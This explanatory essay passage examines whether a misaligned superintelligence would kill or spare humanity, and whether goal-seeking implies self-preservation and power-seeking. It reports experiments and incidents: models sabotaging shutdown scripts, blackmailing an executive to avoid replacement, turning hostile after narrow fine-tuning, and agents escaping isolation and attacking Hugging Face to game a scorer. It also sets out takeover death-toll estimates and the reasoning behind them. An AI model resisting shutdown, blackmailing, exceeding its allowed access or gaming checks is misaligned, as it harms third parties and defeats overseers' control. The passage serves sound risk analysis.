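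Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that a completely indifferent AI would kill people, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent. Yudkowsky thinks this is nearly certain, so it makes no difference to him whether sparing people would take a billionth or a tenth of the AI's resources. Christiano thinks an AI could easily care only a little about people, but is less likely to care too little to give up a billionth of its resources for them. He therefore thinks people are much more likely to survive if sparing them takes so little. He adds that a slight preference for people to die would also outweigh the resources needed to spare them.

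Yudkowsky asks why optimists need the Solar System to be large if the AI cares about people anyway. Its size matters because the more resources the AI has, the less it has to care about people to leave them the Earth. If it could use only the Earth, leaving the planet to humans would mean giving up nearly everything.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, or about 0.1% of his wealth. The same share of an AI's resources would be about a million times what it needs to spare the Earth. Yudkowsky replies that a rich man gives to causes he cares about, which need not include you. Sparing the Earth is equivalent to Arnault giving away $77. If he gave that amount to things chosen at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could pay for.

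Another commenter objected that Arnault turns you down because billions of other people could ask for the same amount, whereas there is only one Earth. But other species could also ask the AI for a planet, and so could the earlier AIs it replaced. People would need a special claim to be treated differently. They have one, since they built the AI and were on the planet before it, but the AI might not care.

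### Slight concern left over from training

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like those of humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would have dealt with people throughout its development, so he finds it hard to be confident that it would not care about them at all. He could accept a 50% chance that it would not care, but not a 90% chance.

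Soares replies that making an AI care about people "a tiny bit" is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He thinks the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about rather than how much. Engineers who could make a superintelligence care about people in the right way would already have solved most of the problem, and could probably make it care more.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes ways that slight concern for humans could go wrong. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences. If it wanted to give free people whatever they wanted, it might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might count nearly all animals as people and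 build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might decide that bodies take up too much matter and keep only digital copies of people's brains.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations rather than predictions. The illustrations show that a little concern for people might not lead to a good future, but they are weaker evidence that everyone would die. In four of the seven outcomes on the page, people are still alive, though often miserable or under the AI's control. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved imitation.

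Another problem, raised by a commenter on Greenblatt's notes, is that an AI might care slightly about people and still devote no resources to them. Suppose a peach is worth $5 to you, an apple is worth five cents, and the shop charges the same for both. Unless you want some variety, you will buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise compare them with whatever else it could have, and choose the alternative. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a month's delay to spare people would lose the AI roughly a third of a galaxy, which is tens of billions of stars.

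Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of concern. Even people who mostly care about doing the greatest good would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy, because they respect the wishes of its inhabitants. An AI with this kind of restraint might have no interest in creating humans but would leave existing ones alone. It could do so without liking people more than stars, as long as it regarded killing them for a small gain as something it doesn't do. Human writing contains a great deal about that rule.

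### Trade and scientific interest

An AI might also keep people alive because they were useful to it. Economists argue that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

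But the argument assumes that Sylvania will go on existing and keep its land. Freedonia might gain more by taking the land than by trading. When cars replaced horses, many horses went to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the hay they ate. An AI would compare what people and its own machines could make for it with the same amount of the Earth's sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if people made more. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

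The biophysicist Stock (2026) is more hopeful in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. Stock argues that an AI would have little reason to get rid of people, because they already work day and night to build data centres, make chips and mine rare earths. This is a good argument about an AI that still depends on human work. But Stock also describes how an AI could kill nearly everyone. It would spend a hundred years making people depend on it while they trained robots to do every job, and then turn itself off. Within months 95% of people would be dead, and the AI could restart and hunt down the rest. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but in this scenario people's usefulness protects them only until robots can replace them.

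The researcher Carl Shulman, who agrees with Christiano almost entirely, adds that people could be valuable for science. For example, an AI that expected to meet aliens might want to study the one species it knew of that had evolved naturally and gone on to build AI. But it might need only stored scans of everyone's brain, or a sample of a few thousand living people. Scientific interest is therefore a better reason to expect some survivors than to expect most people to live.

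### Cooperation with other powerful agents

An AI with no use for people might still keep them so that it could sell them to any aliens it later met who cared about humans. Even Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Only a tiny fraction of aliens would have to be interested, because keeping people takes so few resources. But a commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that these aliens would have to care about humans in particular, and many kind aliens might be just as pleased with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

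A superintelligence might also spare humanity to protect its reputation, since other powerful AIs might not trust one that had destroyed its makers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), which is written for AIs to read, argues that exterminating humanity is against their interests. However, killing people who cannot fight back is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a partner who could, so other AIs might trust it anyway.

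In a stranger version of the argument, the parties never have to meet. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself and cannot communicate with it. The copy will reason as you do and make the same choice. If you cooperate, so will the copy, and you will both do better than if you both betrayed each other.

In a large enough universe, there may be many AIs and civilisations that reason in similar ways. Some would have won control of their part of space, and others would have lost. An AI that uses a billionth of its resources to help the losers near it has some evidence that winners elsewhere are doing the same. Some of the distant losers may share the AI's own goals, so it gains if the winners there are generous. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It is closely related to acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate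 each help the other because they predict that the other will do the same.

Christiano thinks arguments like this are quite strong when sparing people would take so few resources. Soares says ECL has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would accept the reasoning. Even if it did, it would also have to conclude that the other parties wanted it to spare people rather than use the same resources for something else.

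### Caution in case the world is a test

An AI might also behave well because it suspected someone was testing it. Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) turns it into a concrete plan.

In Matolcsi's proposal, a future humanity that has solved the alignment problem and settled much of the universe runs many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. The simulations are detailed enough to fool an AI that has just taken over. If a simulated AI leaves people alone and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, humanity gives it ten real planets. An AI that harms people, or that puts off changing its code until it can find out whether it is in a simulation, gets at most a server to run on.

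An AI that takes over the real world cannot be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one. If the world is real, sparing people costs it one planet, and if the world is a simulation, it earns ten. It should spare people when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A larger reward would lower this threshold. Matolcsi would pay less for each person the AI killed while taking over, but would still pay two planets if it left some people permanently alive and free.

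Matolcsi quotes several objections from Soares. The first is that nobody can say whether the simulators would reward kindness to humans or something else. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants have at least as good a reason as anyone to simulate this moment on Earth. Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what an AI wanted, since it might prefer gold obelisks to paperclips. But people running a simulation could find out by watching the AI. His third objection is that the survivors would rather spend their planets on themselves. Matolcsi replies that only a few of them would need to give up planets, and he promises to do so himself.

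The most serious objection is that humanity may be very unlikely to solve alignment. Some physicists think quantum events split history into many branches. If so, humanity might succeed in other branches even if it fails in ours. Soares says that if success would take 75 lucky coin flips, fewer than one branch in 10²² would succeed, and the survivors could hardly spare a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better, and would count branches starting from 200 years ago, before so much was settled.

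Even with better odds, the plan would work only if the AI committed itself while it was clever enough to follow the argument but not yet clever enough to tell whether its world was real. An AI that never considered the argument, or passed through that stage too quickly, would have no reason to hold back.

### Why the AI might not just leave

Some supporters of faster AI development say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Stock adds that machines work best in a cold vacuum and away from water, so space would suit them better anyway. The argument has some merit. Mercury alone contains enough material to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with a layer more than a millimetre thick, so an AI would not have to take the Earth apart to collect the Sun's light.

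But the AI would start on the Earth, with all the factories, power stations and chips it needed to reach space, and the quickest way to expand might be to build many more of them before leaving. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt estimates that doing more of this growth in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. It could also grow at full speed on the Earth until it could build shelters, and pause only to move people into them, which he thinks would probably take less than a month.

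By the formula above, an AI that delayed by three years would lose about half a billionth of the space it could reach. An AI with a little concern for people might well accept that loss, but an indifferent one would not.

People would not be safe even if one AI did leave. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. The company that made it would consider this a failure and keep building AIs until it had one ambitious enough to be worth selling. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build servants that were not lazy, because that could take the least effort.

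### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, they would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counts drastically changing people without their consent as death, but not uploading them with their consent. By extinction, he means that a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. The table shows his guesses for each cause.

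| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

He starts his reasoning about industrial expansion with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing one another, or might never get round to protecting people. People and organisations seldom act on very minor priorities, even when doing so would take few resources. This leaves about a 70% chance that people have enough protection. He then raises that figure a little, because the AIs might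 care about people much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

He thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead. Training would make humans prominent in an AI's thinking, so it might end up with strange preferences about them, but he expects most AIs to settle on broader goals once they had thought about it.

A slight reason to spare people would do much less to protect them during the takeover. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep everyone alive, but killing a billion people would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%. It would kill them, because an extra 1% chance of getting everything is worth ten million times what it would give up to spare people. Once it had won, the same AI might look after the survivors for as long as they lived. So Greenblatt can think extinction is unlikely and still expect an enormous number of deaths. Christiano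 has a similar view and puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the AI expecting someone else to reward it. In later comments, he gave only a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend even a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give it a reason to do so, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Anyone who agrees with Soares about such trade should therefore expect industry to kill most people. Greenblatt had become somewhat more pessimistic by then and gave a 35% chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity.

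The commenter who doubted that aliens would care about humans in particular gives only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any reason to spare people. Concern picked up in training makes up only about 1 percentage point of that, because the commenter thinks people who could instil real concern in an AI could probably also have prevented the takeover. On these figures, rapid industrial expansion would nearly always kill everyone.

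Another commenter expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, because intermediate death tolls are unlikely. In this view, people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The commenter compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison works best for disasters the AI does not control, such as a pandemic it cannot stop, and less well for killing it could stop at any time.

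## Whether having a goal leads to self-preservation

An AI would have a reason to kill people for threatening it only if it had a reason to keep running. Several writers have argued that almost any goal would provide one. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would have "drives", including one to protect themselves. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts it. Bostrom included survival among his convergent instrumental goals in 2012. Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

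The robot doesn't need an instinct or any fear of death. The argument assumes only four things about it:

1. Its goal is about the world. A chess program tries to win on the board, and the plug in the wall is not part of the game.
2. Its goal extends into the future. An AI that cares only about the next minute loses nothing if someone switches it off tomorrow.
3. It plans coherently. It has to work out that the switch affects the coffee, and then act on that.
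4. It believes that shutdown would defeat its goal. If a second robot will fetch the coffee anyway, this one has no reason to resist.

An AI that meets all four conditions has some reason to avoid shutdown, but the reason may be weak. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen, and that disabling the switch would give it a 2% chance of breaking down. The robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

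### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asking what a perfect planner with an unknown goal would usually do.

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or stay on and move to one of three other end states. It remains forever in the state it chooses, so it should choose the one with the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent random numbers from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. The agent should therefore stay on in three quarters of cases, even though it places no value on staying on for its own sake.

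The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest number in only six of them. This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" goals favour staying on. They take a goal, shuffle which outcome gets which reward, and count the results. Their general theorem guarantees only that at least as many shuffles favour avoiding a particular end state as favour ending up there. But in simple cases like this one, the share that favours shutdown falls as the number of alternatives grows, reaching 1% with 99 other end states.

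They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but ignoring the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in one final state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of scoring the game therefore make it best not to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5, while an agent that can choose the best of three can expect 0.75. But seeking power is not always the best policy. In one of their examples, the option that gives more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

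The theorem makes strong assumptions. It gives every shuffle of a goal equal weight, though Turner and colleagues point out that AI designers try to choose good goals rather than pick them at random. The agent must also plan perfectly in a finite world that it can observe completely, and the shutdown result applies to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but they say the results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

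### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

Bostrom argues that because survival and resources would help an AI, it will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) thinks this step needs much more argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A catastrophe would also require the AI to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. An AI could seek some resources without going that far, just as most people want a salary but very few try to rule the world.

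Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country that seeks power does not necessarily destroy rival countries, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

The bank robbery example works because Thorstad has other values that hold him back. An AI indifferent to people would lack those values, so the example does not show that it would hold back too. Thorstad expects advanced AIs to understand human values much better than proponents of the argument suppose. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Yudkowsky and Soares give such answers little weight, because companies train their models to sound friendly.

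Thorstad also argues that the power-seeking theorem might explain why an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but does not show that an AI would start trying to disempower humanity, since there may be easier ways to avoid shutdown.

He then questions the counting of states. Suppose engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had seven states and the rest of the world had three, Dreamland would be best in seven cases out of ten. By this reasoning, engineers could make AIs safe simply by telling them about Dreamland. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see that the dreams were much the same and value them about equally. If so, the number of states tells us little about what an agent will choose, yet the result about shutdown depends on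 that number.

A defender could answer that the outcomes of staying on differ in ways that matter to many goals. One world may contain a billion times as many paperclips as another, whereas every dream contains the same number. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about which goals AIs are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

Thorstad's last objection is that real values aren't assigned at random. Suppose he rates helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If someone shuffled these numbers among the four actions, a crime would rank highest in 18 of the 24 cases, just as staying on did in the earlier example. But Thorstad's upbringing didn't shuffle his values, so it isn't mere luck that he is not a criminal. He thinks a superintelligence with decent training could likewise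 learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues partly agree, but say it may still be hard to specify a goal that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. So the disagreement is about how reliably training shapes an AI's values, which the theorem does not cover.

### What an agent with random desires would do

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that a superintelligence might have random desires but still finds no general tendency towards self-preservation. The superintelligence might care about anything, including how it gets a result as well as the result itself. If it makes a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

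When Sia has more options or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that give her more choices later, and actions that preserve her current desires. But these actions can still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

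An agent that prefers to have more choices won't necessarily try to stay alive. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette played by an agent called Sia. She can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans starts with the safe option, and all the others start with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

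This result depends on how Gallow chooses the random desires. How much Sia likes one possible world is unrelated to how much she likes any other, even if the two are almost identical. An AI that wanted paperclips would presumably like most worlds with many paperclips, and it would not risk its life just because the risky option allowed more plans. Gallow asked critics of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?* which probability distribution they would use instead. This is a fair question, because the claim that "most" goals favour survival means little without a way to count goals.

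Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the original argument. Survival gives an agent at least as many options as death, and usually more, because a living agent can still do nothing, as a dead one does. If survival requires no sacrifice, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, and may even accept a small risk to improve its chances.

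Most real choices give up some options to gain others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them or raise the chance of one to 25%, with the other nine equally likely in either case. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should rule it out, while one that only wants to bring about a particular outcome should raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out another would raise it only to about 11%. Nobody can say which option an agent will prefer, or which gives it more power, without knowing something about its goals.

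Both agents would benefit from near-absolute power because it would let them bring about almost any outcome they liked. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over, unless it expects to do very well without power or would lose a great deal by trying. The argument is much less informative about AIs in a world with many powerful rivals, where none could hope for that much control. It is therefore stronger for a superintelligence than for the AIs that come before it.

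Even then, one agent can gain power without another losing any. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, which may be the case with people and a misaligned AI.

### Whether an AI would protect its goals

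People could interfere with an AI by retraining it as well as by switching it off, so it matters whether the AI would try to keep its goals. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can take whichever of two results she now prefers, whereas changing them gives her only one. If all three results are equally likely to be the best, she should keep her desires two times out of three. Gallow accepts that Sia might resist if people wanted to shut her down to change her desires.

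*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train is failing to pursue their own goal, but someone who stops wanting to run and then stops training is not. Similarly, an AI that gave up its goal would not be failing to pursue any goal it still had. It might have had bad reasons for giving up the goal, but arguments about instrumental convergence concern how an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it should have.

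A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper thinks this dispute is mostly about the word "goal". On this view, the dangerous AIs are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would expect people to die and would judge that outcome by the values he had before taking the pill. An AI could instead judge each moment by whatever values it had at that moment, and it would then have no reason to protect its present values.

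So even if Southan and colleagues are right about rationality, companies might build AIs that protect their goals. Another reply to the paper says this is likely, because people roughly behave that way and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that do not.

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) predicts the opposite, that a superintelligence would rewrite its goal and then stop working. The example is a program that scores 100 points for solving a sliding-block puzzle and loses one for each move. If the program could change its own scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score without moving a block. Menezes thinks any human-designed superintelligence would eventually find a way to do this, because it could defeat any safeguard humans built.

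The usual answer is that an AI that wanted the puzzle solved would have no reason to make this change, since the blocks would still be out of order. Menezes's argument works better for an AI that wants a high score for its own sake, though even that AI might not be harmless. If the new rule gives every state of the world an infinite score, the AI has no reason to avoid shutdown, which scores as well as anything else. But if the AI wants its computer to keep displaying a high score, it has a reason to protect the computer.

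Menezes does not think such AIs would be safe from the start. Until an AI was clever enough to get past the safeguards on its goal, it could still pursue that goal at people's expense. Better safeguards would make this period longer. Before changing its own goal, the AI could also create other AIs that evolved by natural selection, and those AIs would try to survive.

### Whether survival needs evolution, or a single goal

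Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that the drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, and that people who fear power-hungry AI wrongly attribute them to intelligence. Animals that tried to survive left more descendants than animals that did not, and in some species dominant animals left more than subordinate ones. Engineers build an AI to do a task, and they need not give it either drive, however intelligent it is. Menezes likewise thinks the desire to go on existing belongs to systems that evolved, and that people wrongly assume every intelligent system has it.

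This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would want to live for its own sake, but it does not refute Russell's argument, because the coffee robot's reason to survive comes from its task. Once it had delivered the coffee, the robot would have no further reason to resist shutdown, whereas an animal keeps trying to live even when it has nothing left to do.

AIs might also acquire evolved drives indirectly. Language models learn from the writing of humans, who evolved to fear death, and could learn to imitate that fear. If companies keep copying some AIs and discarding others, as Hendrycks expects, the AIs that are better at getting people to keep them will become more common.

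Amodei objects to a different assumption, that an AI will pursue one narrow goal and choose whatever actions best achieve it. Supporters of the argument expect an AI trained on many tasks to learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and then to seek power in the real world too. Amodei thinks they mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He says models' psychology is much more complicated than supporters assume, and that training can teach models how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve. For example, an assistant that has learned to ask before spending money would not simply use any method that works.

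*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) likewise argues that AI misbehaviour looks human rather than alien. Its examples include cheating, blackmail and a model's choice, in an imaginary scenario, to kill someone to preserve itself. The resemblance counts against the view that AIs have goals utterly unlike ours, but it is not very reassuring about self-preservation, since most humans want to live. A commenter on the essay adds that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

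An AI with many goals would still have a reason to survive, because most of those goals would depend on its survival. But it would also have other things to weigh against survival, just as Thorstad's concern for other people outweighs his use for stolen money. This would protect humanity only if at least one of the AI's goals favoured people.

Amodei still thinks misalignment is a real danger. He points out that models already develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and expects some of these to be persistent and destructive. Training models to do longer tasks also makes them better at sticking to a plan. He thinks there is reason to worry about this even without proof that all AIs will seek power.

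### Which motives remain without self-preservation

If AIs do not protect themselves, their remaining motives for killing people depend on which of the four conditions is false. An AI with no goals about the world would have no motive to kill anyone, though people could still use it as a weapon. An AI that cared only about the next hour would gain nothing by killing people who might interfere next year, or by building factories that would take years to become useful. It could still kill people if that were the fastest way to finish its task. An AI that could not plan coherently might do great damage, but would be unlikely to carry out a long campaign against humanity.

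The other possibility is an AI that makes good long-term plans and still accepts shutdown, perhaps because its makers trained it to or because it expects another AI to finish the work. Fear of interference would then be a much weaker motive for killing people. The AI would have no reason to kill them to stop them from switching it off or bombing its computers. It might still kill to protect the AI that would take over its work, or to remove people who were blocking its current project.

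An AI that condemned humanity would be less affected, since it could be willing to die for its cause. But arguments about what most goals have in common do little to show that such an AI is likely. It would need an unusual final goal, which would have to come from something specific in its training.

An AI that was indifferent to people would also still be dangerous, like the paperclip maximiser that lets people switch it off. But it would have to want a great deal of land or energy to be a threat, and Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources either. If Sia wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking you apart for your atoms would delay the delivery.

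## What present AI systems show about motives

Arguments about ideal agents don't show what goals real AIs pick up in training. Researchers can look for signs of those goals in today's language models, many of which work as agents, running programs and sending messages for hours on their own. Some of these agents have resisted shutdown, and others have attacked real people's computers.

It is harder to tell why an AI agent did harm than to tell what it did. The agent may have misunderstood its situation, acted out a familiar kind of story, taken the harm to be part of its task, or suspected that it was being tested and nothing was real. Most models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This helps, but it can omit the real reason or give a false one.

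### Resisting shutdown and replacement

In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it did. In later tests of 13 models, the highest sabotage rate under any set of instructions was 97%.

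The models may have resisted because they were told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with an added sentence saying that accepting shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models had misjudged what their users wanted most. The added sentence would not so easily have stopped a robot that resisted because it cared about the coffee.

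Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still interfered with shutdown at times after being explicitly told not to, and that wording suggesting self-preservation affected how often they did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether this is strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. It argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could even be evidence against widespread resistance.

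Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave models a stronger reason to resist. In its best-known scenario, a model managing email for a fictional company reads that an executive will replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Of the 16 models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme version, the executive is stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. More than half of the models were willing to cancel it.

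To find out what drove the models, Lynch and colleagues varied whether the models faced replacement and whether their goal conflicted with the company's. Either condition alone could lead to harmful behaviour, and when neither was present the models almost never did harm. Some models resisted being replaced even when the new model had the same goal. The coffee argument cannot explain this, since the replacement would have carried on the work. The models may have learned something like a fear of death from human writing, or they may have recognised a story in which the threatened character fights back.

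The scenario resembles a story, with a secret and a deadline placed where the model will find both. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that the models' harmful behaviour was not only a result of treating the scenario as fiction. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

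According to the version of Anthropic's write-up reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the company knew of no such case outside experiments, and the blackmail scenario tested a response to an immediate threat, not action against people who might become a threat later. An AI that killed everyone as a precaution would be acting against possible future threats.

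### Hostility after narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) produced hostile models unintentionally. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with code that has security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about humanity. When asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, or that it would slaughter its opponents. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

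Betley and colleagues then trained another model on the same flawed code, but this time the users in the training data requested flawed code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The hostility seems to have depended on what secretly supplying bad code implied about the assistant. The hostile model also refused many harmful requests that a model trained to obey them would accept, so it had not simply lost the habit of refusing.

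These results fit Amodei's view that training selects among characters a model already knows. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity, associated with villains in the model's training text, that grew stronger in misaligned models. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored a model to normal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

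Even if this behavior is role-play, it can be dangerous, because an AI that acted out a villain with real weapons would kill real people. But Betley and colleagues mostly measured what the models said. Four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and an AI that turned against humanity in only one conversation out of five would have trouble carrying out a long plan. The experiment shows that hostility can arise by accident, but it is much weaker evidence that the hostility would be stable.

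### A break-in to learn about the scoring

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to do that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

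*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaw. They thought a second check would be run on the record of their work and that they would fail it for this, so they looked for ways to fool the check and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

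METR used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
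| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, but none of them describes dislike of Hugging Face or of people. The agents were not confused about what they were allowed to do. METR found many that wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none that concluded it was part of it. They were trying to get a passing score, not just following the task, since their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw. Some may have obeyed other agents out of habit, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

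The agents showed some concern about the harm. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on with the attack. When an agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. But such concerns rarely changed the agents' behavior much. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

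This looks like the slight concern that Christiano expects AIs to have. The agents showed restraint when it only slightly reduced their chance of passing, but very little when it meant giving up the attack. This modestly supports the idea that a superintelligence might spare people if it lost almost nothing by doing so. It also suggests that a slight concern may do little to protect people when an AI thinks it has something to gain.

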